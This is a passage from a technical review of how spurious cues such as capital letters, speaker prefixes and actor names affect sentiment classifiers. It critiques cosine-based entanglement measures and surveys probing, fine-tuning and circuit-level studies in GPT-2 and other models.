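Angles measured from these directions can be badly wrong. The true angle between the sentiment and Spielberg directions is 90°, but suppose a researcher estimates both from the same reviews. By symmetry, the mean difference between reviews that name Spielberg and those that don't is (0.8, 1). Its cosine with the estimated sentiment direction is 1.6/1.64 = 0.98, an angle of about 13°. Using discriminants instead of mean differences gives 29°. The researcher would conclude that the network represents sentiment and Spielberg in almost the same direction, though the overlap comes entirely from the choice of reviews.

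Cosines can also be misleadingly low. Khan and colleagues compared their sentiment direction with one based on texts labelled with emotions such as joy and anger, and got a cosine of 0.04 on SST-2 in the smaller model. The cause was a single component that accounted for 99.7% of the variation among neutral texts. When they removed it from the emotion direction, the cosine rose to 0.60, although the emotion features predicted sentiment about equally well with and without it.

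### The tilt in real probes

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, ran a close counterpart of this model on Amazon reviews, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One of his cues was first-person wording, such as "I" and "my", which is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, appearing in 66% of negative and 68% of positive ones. Klein selected training reviews so that the cue matched the label 90% of the time, then fitted a range of probes to the models' representations. To test the probes, he had a language model add or remove first-person wording without changing the opinion. He expressed the average change in a probe's score as a share of the gap between the positive and negative classes.

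Among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best (about 0.99), this share ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 in Qwen and from 0.06 to 0.25 in Gemma, so a high AUC did not show which probes relied more on the cue. When the training reviews were balanced, the average shift on Amazon stayed within 0.08 of zero for nearly all settings of the best probes.

In the two-coordinate model, the same measure would be 0.8 for the mean difference and 0.59 for the discriminant. The shifts on Amazon are smaller, probably because these models encode sentiment very clearly. If the noise in the sentiment coordinate had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the discriminant would point along (1, 0.15), which is about what Klein found.

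His other cue in these reviews was negation, which does go with negative opinions and appeared in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. Yet with the same 90% match in training, the median shift among competitive probes was only 0.05–0.06, compared with 0.12–0.17 for first-person wording. The probes' reliance on a cue thus came from the correlation in their training data, not from how the cue behaves in ordinary reviews.

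Balancing the data only partly solved the problem when the cue was itself a kind of sentiment. Klein trained probes on restaurant reviews to classify the opinion of the service, with the opinion of the food as the cue. With correlated data, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 0.54–0.83 of the class gap for the best Qwen probes. With balanced data, the shift was still 0.02–0.28. The directions for the two opinions had cosines of 0.65–0.83, so part of the overlap seems to be in the representation itself.

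Weaker correlations may do less harm. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences in which positive sentiment was correlated with scientific subject matter to varying degrees, and trained probes on two small models. The correlation between the probes' scores and the true labels stayed steady until the correlation between sentiment and subject reached about 0.5, then declined. But this measure is not very sensitive to tilt. In the two-coordinate model, ρ = 0.5 turns the discriminant by 16°, yet the correlation between its score and the true sentiment on balanced data falls only from 0.71 to 0.68.

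The same problem occurs with images. *Probing the Probes* trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object in photographs, using the representations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, the researchers collected images that an ordinary probe had wrongly flagged as containing it. They then trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without the object. The second horse probe, for example, was trained without any images of horses but could still detect them. The second probes had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing, and the two kinds of probe had an average cosine of 0.62. Some similarity is inevitable, because the second probe was trained on the first one's mistakes. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence of the problem, because it was measured on images that neither probe was trained on. Visualisations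 suggested that some probes also responded to an object's usual surroundings, such as roads and vegetation in the case of the car probe.

### Choosing between the mean difference and logistic regression

In the two-coordinate model, the discriminant tilts less than the mean difference, but this depends on the noise. Its slope is

0.8 × (variance of the sentiment coordinate within a class) / (variance of the cue coordinate within a class)

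while the slope of the mean difference is always 0.8. If sentiment is the cleaner signal, the discriminant stays closer to it. If the cue is cleaner, as capital letters might be, the discriminant leans further towards the cue. With a noise variance of 0.04 in the cue coordinate, it points along (1, 2), which is 63° from sentiment. Logistic regression is therefore a poor choice when the cue is easy to detect and the sentiment is subtle.

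The discriminant can also point away from the sentiment direction when no cue correlates with the label. Suppose the data are balanced, but the formality of the wording moves representations along (0.6, 0.8) with variance 4, on top of the cue and the usual noise. Formality is unrelated to sentiment, so it cancels out of the averages and the mean difference is exactly (1, 0). The discriminant is (1, −0.42), about 23° from the mean difference. Subtracting some of the second coordinate removes part of the formality from the first, which raises accuracy from 74% to 78%. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) illustrates a similar case where a second, slanted feature turns a classifier's weight vector away from the feature it should detect.

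So the better direction for reading sentiment need not be the better one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with 2,000 Yelp reviews and three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A representation has thousands of entries, and they had too few reviews to estimate and invert Σ reliably. They therefore used

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

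where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one gives more weight to the covariance. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally.

The best directions for reading sentiment had AUCs of 0.97–0.98 and used a fairly small λ. The mean difference had much lower AUCs, 0.60–0.89 across sentiment and a second concept, truthfulness. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference in every model. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference did, but this advantage remained only in Qwen when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for reading and steering. In that test, a direction near the best one for reading had only 22–54% of the mean difference's steering effect.

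These results favour logistic regression or a regularised discriminant for classifying texts, and the mean difference for steering. They don't show which approach is better for measuring the angle between sentiment and a cue, because correlations in the data affect both. Pooling reviews from several sources doesn't necessarily help. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) points out that a single direction fitted to pooled data can partly capture differences between the sources, and proposes fitting a shared direction plus a separate correction for each source.

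For a known cue, the simplest remedy is to balance it across the labels before fitting either direction. If there are too few reviews for that, Klein suggests choosing among candidate probes by their AUC on texts where the cue and the label disagree. This requires cue labels but no edited texts. On the first-person test, it lowered the average shift from 0.17 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.10 to 0.08 in Gemma, and reduced ordinary AUC by only about 0.002. A high AUC on the texts where cue and label disagree does not prove that the direction is free of the cue, because a probe that used only the cue, with its sign reversed, would score perfectly.

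## The angle between the cue direction and the sentiment direction

If capital letters and negative wording move a representation in nearly the same direction, a sentiment classifier will react to capitals too. The angle between a cue's direction and the sentiment direction might therefore show which cues are harmful. Singh uses this angle as a diagnostic and argues that a cue does serious damage when its direction lines up with the sentiment direction, and much less when the two are nearly perpendicular.

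### Measuring entanglement

Singh's measure is called Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement (CDRE). It compares two logistic-regression probes at the same layer, one trained to predict sentiment and the other to predict the cue. If their weight vectors are p and q,

CDRE = |p·q| / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The absolute cosine of the cue and sentiment vectors measures the angle between them. Singh prefers this measure to the cue probe's accuracy because a network can encode a cue very clearly and still represent it separately from sentiment.

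Singh fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on SST-2 sentences with one of the two artificial cues described earlier, the capitals or the speaker prefix. After each tenth of the training, Singh averaged each sentence's token representations at every layer and fitted new probes to a separate set of 100 sentences.

The share of training sentences with the cue varied from run to run. With 2,000 training sentences and no capitals, Llama was right on 93.2% of ordinary test sentences and Gemma on 91.8%. At 99% these figures fell to 49.0% and 60.2%. The robustness gap grew unevenly along the way:

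| Share of training sentences that follow the capitals pattern | Llama's gap | Gemma's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4 points | 17.4 points |
| 95% | 17.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 99% | 51 points | 39 points |

The jump at the end probably reflects how few counterexamples remained. At 95%, 100 of the 2,000 sentences were left unchanged, but at 99% only 20 were. About ten of those would be negative, and they were the model's only examples of negative sentences in lower case.

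The prefix did less harm in the same sweep, with gaps of about 30 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma at 99%. Llama's gap is still substantial, as large as the one that capitals caused in Llama after training on 10,000 sentences.

### Does CDRE track the damage?

For the runs with 99% of sentences following the pattern, Singh reports these final values, alongside gaps from training on 10,000 sentences:

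| Cue | Model | Final CDRE | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 0.28 | 30.2 points |
| Capitals | Gemma | 0.23 | 37.4 points |
| Prefix | Llama | 0.007 | 14.0 points |
| Prefix | Gemma | 0.009 | 11.5 points |

CDRE correctly ranks capitals as the more harmful cue. The cue probe's accuracy alone could not have shown this, since it was perfect or nearly so for the prefix. Within each cue, however, the model with the lower CDRE has the larger gap. The evidence that CDRE predicts harm is therefore only a comparison between two cues, which differ in many other ways.

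The values plotted for the prefix in the appendix are also much higher than those in the text. The curves for the deeper layers lie at roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for Llama and 0.08 to 0.14 for Gemma, around ten times the final values in the table. For capitals, Gemma is above Llama in the appendix (about 0.33 against 0.27) but below it in the text. The curves may come from the shorter runs with 2,000 sentences, but Singh does not explain the difference.

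It matters which figures are right because of a third cue, word overlap in MNLI, a language-inference task. Singh counts overlap among the entangled cues. The plotted CDRE for overlap is about 0.10 to 0.15 for Llama and 0.06 to 0.11 for Gemma, with gaps of 15.0 and 13.0 points. By the plotted values, overlap and the prefix are about equally entangled and harmful, so there is no reason to call one of them separated.

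Singh also suggests that CDRE could serve as a warning during training, because it sometimes rises before accuracy falls. The plots give little support for this for capitals. In the appendix curves, CDRE is high almost from the start and stays within a band of about 0.02 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma from the first checkpoints on. All the plotted curves are for heavily biased training, so they don't show whether CDRE would have been lower with a weaker correlation.

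### Two differences between capitals and the prefix

The contrast between the two cues may be partly due to how the experiment handled them. SST-2 sentences are already in lower case, so putting the positive ones in lower case changes nothing. A test set without the pattern is therefore all lower case, and a classifier that treats lower case as a sign of positive sentiment would get the negative sentences wrong and score about 50%, as Llama did. Removing the prefix, by contrast, leaves a sentence with no cue, so the classifier can still use the words.

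The accuracy gap depends on how the test changes the cue, as a small model shows. Let the score be s + c, where s is the sentence's sentiment (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and c is the cue (+1 or −1). When the cue agrees with the label, accuracy is 97.7%. When the cue is missing, c is 0 and accuracy falls to 84.1%, a gap of 14 points. If every sentence instead has c = +1, as with lower case, accuracy stays at 97.7% for positive sentences but falls to 50% for negative ones, and the overall gap is 24 points. The classifier relies on the cue equally in both cases. Attaching "Speaker 1:" to negative sentences would have made the comparison with capitals fairer.

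The probe set may have a similar problem. Singh describes it as balanced, with "a 50/50 shortcut mix". That could mean each cue value occurs equally often with both labels, which would be the right design. It could also mean half the sentences follow the training pattern and half are untouched, and the cue probe is trained to tell the two apart.

On the second reading, a near-zero CDRE for the prefix is almost guaranteed. Sentences with a prefix differ from sentences without one mainly in having a prefix, which is unrelated to sentiment. This probe would not measure the difference between "Speaker 1:" and "Speaker 2:", which could mislead the classifier.

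For capitals, the same reading produces overlap even if the network keeps capitals and sentiment perfectly separate. Suppose positive and negative sentences sit at u and −u, and capitals add a vector c, where u and c have length 1 and are at right angles. Only the negative sentences in the patterned half are in capitals, so the two halves differ by c/2 on average. Positive and negative sentences differ by 2u − c/2, because half of the negative sentences are in capitals. The cosine between these two differences is −0.24, so the entanglement is 0.24. The lengths are arbitrary and real probes are not simple mean differences, so the resemblance to Singh's 0.28 and 0.23 is not evidence that this happened. But the composition of the probe set can produce values of that size, much as correlated reviews can make two perpendicular directions look almost parallel.

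### Why a right angle does not make a cue harmless

Even a perfect measurement of the angle would leave out something essential, which is the head that computes the prediction. Let u be the sentiment direction and v the cue direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the head is

w = αu + βv

and a text's representation is h = su + cv, where s is the strength of its sentiment and c the strength of its cue. Because u·v = 0, the score is

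w·h = αs + βc

Adding the cue to a text changes the score by β for every unit of c. The angle between u and v is 90° for any β, so it doesn't show whether the head ignores the cue (β = 0) or relies on it more than on sentiment (β > α). *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) defines a linear classifier as using a spurious feature if it has nonzero weights on that feature, with no condition on angles.

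The angle between the head and the cue direction does depend on β:

cos(w, v) = β / √(α² + β²)

In the small model above, α and β are both 1. The sentiment and cue directions are at right angles, so CDRE would be zero, but the head is at 45° to the cue and the gap is 14 points. Something similar probably happened with the prefix, where Llama's gap was also 14.0 points.

If u and v are not at right angles but have cosine ρ, the effect of the cue becomes

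w·v = αρ + β

The term αρ comes from overlap. A head that weights only sentiment still responds somewhat to the cue, because the cue moves texts along the sentiment direction. The term β is the weight that training has put on the cue separately. CDRE is an attempt to measure ρ, so it does not capture β. The two terms can also cancel, as when ρ = 0.28 and a head with α = 1 and β = −0.28 does not respond to the cue. A high CDRE is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to rely on a cue.

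Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derived a formula for the worst group's error that makes the same point. In the usual case, where the worst group is the one in which the cue misleads,

worst-group error = Φ(½S − ½C)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S is the alignment between the head and the cue direction, multiplied by how far apart the cue moves texts with the same label. C is the corresponding product for the direction that separates the labels. With C = 3 and S = 0, the error is 6.7%, and raising S to 2 increases it to 30.9%. The formula has no separate term for the angle between the cue direction and the label direction. Park and colleagues then use both products in a training penalty.

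The formula also shows that even the angle between the cue direction and the head's weight vector is not enough to predict how much harm a cue will do. If adding the cue shifts the representation by d, a linear head's score changes by w·d, which depends on the size of the shift as well as the angle. A large shift can therefore reverse predictions even if it is nearly perpendicular to the weight vector, and a small enough shift will do little harm at any angle. A cue swap measures the change in score without any geometry. Geometry is useful afterwards for working out whether the change comes from overlap between the cue and sentiment directions or from a separate weight on the cue.

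All of this applies to the layer that feeds the head. At earlier layers, the rest of the network takes the place of w and may not be linear. Singh's probes use an average over all tokens, whereas classifiers built on models like Llama commonly use only the last token. The probes may therefore have derived their directions from a somewhat different vector than the one that determined the prediction.

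### What counts as a small cosine

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Their average absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of dimensions. Representations have 2,048 dimensions in Llama 3.2 1B and 1,152 in Gemma 3 1B, so random directions would have average absolute cosines of about 0.018 and 0.024. The reported values for the prefix are below both. These values are consistent with the network representing the prefix separately from sentiment, but they are equally consistent with the two probe vectors being unrelated to each other and to the classifier.

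*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that several papers presented right angles between unrelated concepts as a sign of meaningful structure. Others then observed that random concepts are also nearly perpendicular, which made the right angles much weaker evidence.

The level expected by chance may be considerably higher for Singh's probes. With the usual settings, logistic regression's weight vector is a linear combination of the training representations, so both probes lie in the space spanned by the representations of the same 100 sentences. In 100 dimensions, two random directions have a typical absolute cosine of 0.08. The prefix values in the appendix are not far above this level, and 0.28 is clearly above it but less remarkable than it would be in 2,048 dimensions. Shuffling the cue labels many times and retraining the cue probe each time would show the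 range of cosines to expect by chance.

A small cosine between two probes also does not imply that the network processes the two properties separately. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes probes trained to predict when either of two misleading cues would sway a language model on physics questions. The weight vectors for the two cues had a cosine of 0.018 at layer 16 and no more than 0.03 at any layer, and a probe for one cue performed at about chance on the other. But the same attention heads contributed causally to both cues' effects, which the comparison of probes had not revealed.

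### The choice of coordinates

Cosines also depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its information. For example, one network might represent each text as (sentiment, cue) and apply the head (2, 1), so that the score is 2 × sentiment + cue. Another might store the same information as (sentiment + cue, cue) and apply the head (2, −1). Its score is 2 × (sentiment + cue) − cue, which equals the first network's score for every text. In the first network, sentiment and the cue move a text along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. In the second, they move it along (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. Sentiment and the cue can therefore appear perfectly separated in one classifier and heavily entangled in another that makes identical predictions.

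*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) proves that, in general, an invertible linear change of coordinates can change the cosines while keeping all the information. The change in score, w·d, stays the same. In the example, w·d is (2, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 in the original coordinates and (2, −1)·(1, 1) = 1 in the new ones.

Such a change affects probe weights differently from the directions in which texts move. To read sentiment from the new coordinates, a probe has to subtract the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), while the weights for the cue are still (0, 1). The cosine between these two sets of weights is −0.71, whereas the cosine between the directions of movement is positive. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues for this reason that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object,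 though both are lists of the same length. Treating them as interchangeable requires a further assumption about how to measure distance.

The distinction matters in practice for CDRE, which uses probe weights. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested how well such weights recover the direction in which a known feature moves an image classifier's representations. They added the feature themselves, for example by stamping a date on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could compare each image with and without it. The difference between class averages was closer to the true direction than the probe weights were at every layer of the network they examined, although the probe weights separated the two classes better. The angle between two probes can therefore change because the probes are correcting for an unrelated feature.

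To compare directions of movement, a researcher could instead average the changes that counterfactual edits produce in the representations. The comparison would still depend on the coordinates.

### How fine-tuning moves a word

Training can increase a cue's effect, αρ + β, by changing either term. If the network's layers are frozen, only the head can change. Fine-tuning the whole network can also move the cue towards the sentiment direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this movement, based on which words end up near each other.

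They took 50,000 Amazon reviews and filtered them so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the result. To find a word's nearest neighbours, they fed the word to the model alone, averaged the last layer's output, and picked the other entries in the model's 50,265-token vocabulary whose representations had the highest cosine with that average.

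| Word | Some neighbours before fine-tuning | Some neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| spielberg | spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg | exquisite, important, remarkable |

The last row comes from a model fine-tuned on unfiltered SST-2, where 92% of the sentences with Spielberg's name are positive. Fine-tuning changes the neighbours of his name from mostly similar-looking surnames to words of praise.

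Chew and colleagues also measured the shift by giving a word's 100 nearest neighbours, from before and after fine-tuning, to a reference classifier trained on unfiltered reviews. The word's score is the average change in the probability that this classifier assigns to one of the two labels. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the filtered reviews, compared with 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which had been one of the closest neighbours of "movie", scored only 0.03 in both cases, so fine-tuning did not simply make the model associate the whole subject with negative sentiment.

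The filtered model was right on 95.7% of test reviews that followed the pattern but only 53.3% of ordinary reviews that contained one of the two words. A model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on the same ordinary reviews. The two words also moved towards sentiment words, though less clearly, when the correlation was 80% or 90% instead of perfect.

Chew and colleagues regard this movement as the central problem, since a classifier can't distinguish a spurious word from a genuine one if their representations are similar, and they propose ways to restrict it during fine-tuning. But the movement may be more a symptom than a cause. The last layer feeds the classification head, and fine-tuning trains that layer to separate positive inputs from negative ones. A model that labels the single word "movie" negative will probably place it near other inputs that it labels negative, whatever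 the reason for the label. Moving the word's representation back while leaving the rest of the network unchanged would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The score detects spurious tokens moderately well. Human annotators judged 53% of the 50 highest-scoring SST-2 tokens to be spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method of comparing datasets. The reference classifier was the fine-tuned model itself, because nobody has an unbiased one for ordinary data. The annotators accepted "not" as spurious, which again shows how much the results depend on the definition of "spurious".

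The results for "spielberg" also make Singh's prefix harder to explain. If a classifier's last layer places the cues it uses near words of the matching sentiment, "Speaker 1:" should have moved towards praise, and the final CDRE should not be close to zero. This result would make sense if the cue probe detected only whether a prefix was present, or if the head gave the prefix its own weight.

### The size of the cue's effect on the representation

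When a cue and a label always occur together in training, a classifier has no way to tell which one it is supposed to learn. The angle between them then turns out to be irrelevant for a simple probe. Let a be the difference that the intended property makes to the representation and b the difference that the cue makes. A mean-difference probe trained on texts in which the two always agree has the weight vector a + b. In a text where they conflict, the representation lies along a − b, so the score is proportional to

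(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The terms in a·b cancel, and with them the angle. The probe follows whichever property moves the representation further.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested this by setting 37 properties of text against each other in pairs. The properties included capital letters, hedging, Spanish rather than English, and false statements. In each contest, the two properties always occurred together in the training texts, and the researchers then checked which one the classifier followed when a text had only one of them. They could build 663 pairs and ran each in both orientations (for example, confident passages in capitals, then hedged passages in capitals), for 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which they either fine-tuned or left unchanged and fitted with a linear probe.

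They then gave each property a number, its "feature strength", so that the difference between two properties' strengths matched the log-odds margin of their contest. Chess ratings work in a similar way. When they left a pair out and predicted its margin from the other contests, the strengths explained 85% of the variance for probes and 74% for fine-tuned models. The predicted winner was correct in 96.5% of pairs for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models.

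For probes, a property's strength depended almost entirely on how far it moved the average representation, as the formula implies. Fine-tuned models were less predictable. For them, the rank correlation between a property's strength and the size of the movement was 0.63 when the researchers averaged over the whole passage, and 0.85 when they measured it at the final token, where the model was about to answer. Marks that occur once in a passage, such as a random string of characters, influenced fine-tuned models much more than their effect on the average would suggest. A speaker prefix is such a mark, so averaging over tokens may also understate its importance in Singh's models.

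Reversing the orientation of a pair changes the probe's weights to a − b and the conflicting texts to a + b, so the result is the same. In the experiment, reversals rarely changed the winner for probes but sometimes did for fine-tuned models. One fine-tuned model learned mood when happy passages were confident, and confidence when happy passages were hedged. This tended to happen when the representations of the two properties overlapped, so the angle may matter more when the whole network is trained. But some overlapping pairs did not show this effect, and the researchers could not find a rule for when it occurs. AI agents ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the overall pattern deserves more confidence than any single figure.

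### The same question in image classifiers

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) use a measure much like CDRE but based on averages instead of probes. For two classes, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the line that joins the class averages and the line that joins the averages of examples with and without the cue. They tested it only on images. In one test, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the cue was being male, because few of the men are blond.

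Deng and colleagues warn that unequal class shares can tilt the cue direction towards the sentiment direction, so the measure can be high even if the cue makes no difference within either class. Within each class, they also compute the distance between the average representations with and without the cue, and they use it in a training penalty. This distance avoids the effect of unequal class shares, but it depends on the overall scale of the representations and still doesn't show whether the classifier uses the cue.

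Their results include a clear case in which closer alignment did not mean greater reliance on the cue. An ordinarily trained network had a squared cosine of 0.40 and classified 43.9% of its worst group correctly. A network trained to minimise its worst-group loss had a slightly higher squared cosine, 0.47, but classified 86.3% of its worst group correctly.

They then froze the second network's representations and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced photographs. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, even though the representations, and therefore the angle between the class direction and the cue direction, had not changed.

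## How a cue reaches the prediction inside the network

An actor's name may take up only two tokens in the middle of a review, but GPT-2 makes its prediction at the last token, so some part of the network has to carry information from the name to the end of the text. Eshuijs and colleagues planted the names of "Good" and "Bad" actors in GPT-2's training reviews and traced the path this information takes.

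### The parts of the network

Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to a token's representation instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP block is a small network that processes each token separately, so it can't move information between tokens. The final representation is

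h = e + Σ (attention outputs + MLP outputs)

where e is the token's initial representation and the sum runs over all layers.

The model's raw score for a possible next token is a logit, and the classifier's decision depends on the logit difference, the score for "B" (positive) minus the score for "A" (negative). This equals w·h, where w is the weight vector for "B" minus the one for "A". GPT-2 thus ends in the same kind of linear head as the simpler classifiers, and since h is a sum, each component makes its own direct contribution to the score. (A final step rescales h, but researchers usually treat the scale as fixed.)

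A component can also act indirectly, by changing what later components do. Path patching separates direct from indirect effects. Researchers run the model on two versions of a review, one with the original actor and one with a different actor, for example Adam Sandler. They then rerun the first version, but use the value from the Sandler run for what one component sends to one other component or directly to the output.

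Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 with the original actor and −1.0 with Sandler. If replacing what one head sends to the output lowers the difference from 2.0 to 0.5, that direct path accounts for 1.5 of the 3-point drop. Repeating the procedure for the components that feed this head traces the path back towards the name.

### From the name to the label

In GPT-2, the cue reaches the prediction in two main stages. MLP blocks in the early layers enrich the representation of the actor's name at its own position. Attention heads in the last layers then pick up this information and push the score towards the label that went with that actor in training. Eshuijs and colleagues call these heads Label Heads. The most important is head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, both counted from zero).

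They describe the resulting decisions as premature. In GPT-2, each token can use only the tokens before it, so the information stored at the name can't reflect anything later in the review. If the text continues "Sandler is a revelation here", the head still picks up a negative signal from the name. The same would be true of "dreadful" in "dreadful is the last word I'd use", although "dreadful" is usually good evidence of the opinion and the name is not evidence at all.

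To check whether these components explain the behaviour, Eshuijs and colleagues patched the whole circuit and compared the change in accuracy with the full effect of the name. The circuit restored 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. It therefore accounts for most of the effect, but other heads or MLP blocks must also contribute, either directly or by changing how the network processes the rest of the review.

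Accuracy changes only when a score crosses zero, so the missing 43% and 31% do not measure how much of the name's signal travels outside the circuit. Suppose a Bad actor's name lowers the score by 5, of which 3 comes through the circuit. Of 100 positive reviews that the name turns negative, suppose 10 would otherwise score 1, 50 would score 2.5 and 40 would score 4. The circuit alone would turn 60 of them negative. With the circuit switched off, the remaining drop of 2 would turn only 10 negative. The circuit would therefore restore 60% of the effect when acting alone, while switching it off would remove 90%.

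### Head-based Token Attribution

A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so its direct effect on the score can be divided among them. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which Eshuijs and colleagues developed from their findings, uses this to trace a Label Head's decision back to the text. For token i, the calculation is

HTA(i) = Σₕ aₕᵢ · (w · Mₕxᵢ)

Here aₕᵢ is the share of its attention that head h gives to the token, xᵢ is the token's representation when it enters the head, and Mₕ is the matrix that turns this representation into what the head copies. HTA multiplies the head's attention to a token by how far the copied information moves the score, and sums the results over the chosen heads. If a head gives 60% of its attention to "Sandler" and 30% to "funny", and their copied information moves the score by −5 and +2, the two words get HTA scores of −3.0 and +0.6.

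They compared HTA with two general-purpose methods. LIME hides random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model whose weights become the words' scores. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. Both measure a word's total effect on the final output, while HTA measures only the effect that passes through particular heads, so it is less complete but identifies components that a developer could switch off. HTA needs one run of the model per review, while LIME needs many.

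Eshuijs and colleagues found HTA effective at detecting the planted names, but detection was easier because they had located the heads using names they already knew to be cues. A developer looking for an unknown cue would have to choose the heads another way, for instance by their average effect on the score in ordinary reviews.

HTA also scores token positions rather than words. By the last layers, a token's representation contains information from the text before it. Tigges and colleagues found that commas can carry the sentiment of a whole clause, so a high HTA score for a comma would not mean that the classifier uses punctuation itself as a cue. A name can carry the sentiment of the preceding words in the same way. Comparing HTA scores for the same review with two different names would help separate the effect of the name itself from the sentiment it carries from earlier words.

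### Switching off the heads

If the Label Heads mostly carry the cue, a developer could reduce its effect by switching them off, without retraining the model. When Eshuijs and colleagues did this, the average accuracy drop from misleading names (ACAC) fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors barely changed.

This is better evidence than a drop in ACAC alone. Switching off enough of the network would also lower ACAC, because a name can't reduce the accuracy of a classifier that already guesses at random.

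The repair is specific to one trained model. In GPT-2 models trained with other actors, different heads were the most important, so a developer would have to repeat the search after each training run. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for switched-off heads, which makes the switched-off heads look less important than they are. Head 11.2 is less exposed to this problem than most because it is in the last layer, where only the MLP block comes after it.

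### Cues that many heads carry

Other networks can use many more attention heads to carry a cue to the prediction. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter classifier that receives a text, a question and a list of possible answers. Each answer has a name, such as "positive", and a description meant to define it. In 951 questions, including 127 about sentiment, they moved every name to another answer's description. Their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the answer with the familiar name 59% of the time overall and 94% of the time on the sentiment questions.

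Laya computes each answer's score at a marker token placed before the answer. On a sample of 320 questions, blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 (of 28) reduced the share of choices that followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. With the names in their proper places, accuracy was 90.0% with the block and 90.3% without it. Blocking other connections, such as those from the markers to the question or the text, changed the share by at most 5.9 points, except that blocking access to the descriptions raised it.

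No single head had an effect comparable to blocking these connections. The table shows what happened when they switched off the heads with the largest effects. They had chosen these heads on two other tasks, so the first column covers only sentiment and a task about hardware failures:

| Heads switched off | Choices that follow the misplaced name | Accuracy with names in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
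| Top 10 | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 40 | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 | 29.4% | 41.9% |

Switching off heads would be a poor repair for Laya, because the heads that attend to the names also have other functions. Blocking one kind of connection within them is much more selective. Attention weights alone are also a poor guide to a head's effect. In the experiment, how much each of Laya's 448 heads attended to the names had almost no correlation (0.01) with the effect of switching it off. HTA's second factor, the effect of what the head copies, is meant to address this.

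Retraining may leave such a route in place. Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned Laya on examples with scrambled names. The retrained model followed misplaced names only 11.2% of the time, but this rose to 55.9% when the researchers blocked the markers' access to the descriptions in the same four layers. The model could still use the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. A classifier can do well on a cue swap because it has stronger evidence, and the cue may regain its influence on texts that lack that evidence.

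Late attention also causes errors in larger models, on a task other than sentiment. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model preferred the right answer for 50.5% of negated prompts and 95.2% of the same prompts without the negation. Yet adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 97.4% of cases, so the model was processing it.

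They then stopped attention heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. This raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8% and also helped in the five other models they tested. The gains are somewhat inflated because they reported the best layer for each model. But the pattern resembles that of the actor experiment, with late heads promoting an association even though the network has already computed something better.

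### A pathway that the search creates

Path patching with whole heads uses components the network already has. Other methods search for a direction inside a representation, which can join two unrelated directions into a pathway the network does not normally use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how this happens with distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps one component between two texts and adjusts the direction until the output changes.

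Suppose a representation has two entries. The first is the topic, 1 for a film and −1 for a meal, and the second is the sentiment. The score is the sentiment entry alone, so the topic has no effect on it. A mildly negative meal review is (−1, −0.5), and an equally negative film review is (1, −0.5). Copying the topic from the film review to the meal review gives (1, −0.5), and the score is still −0.5.

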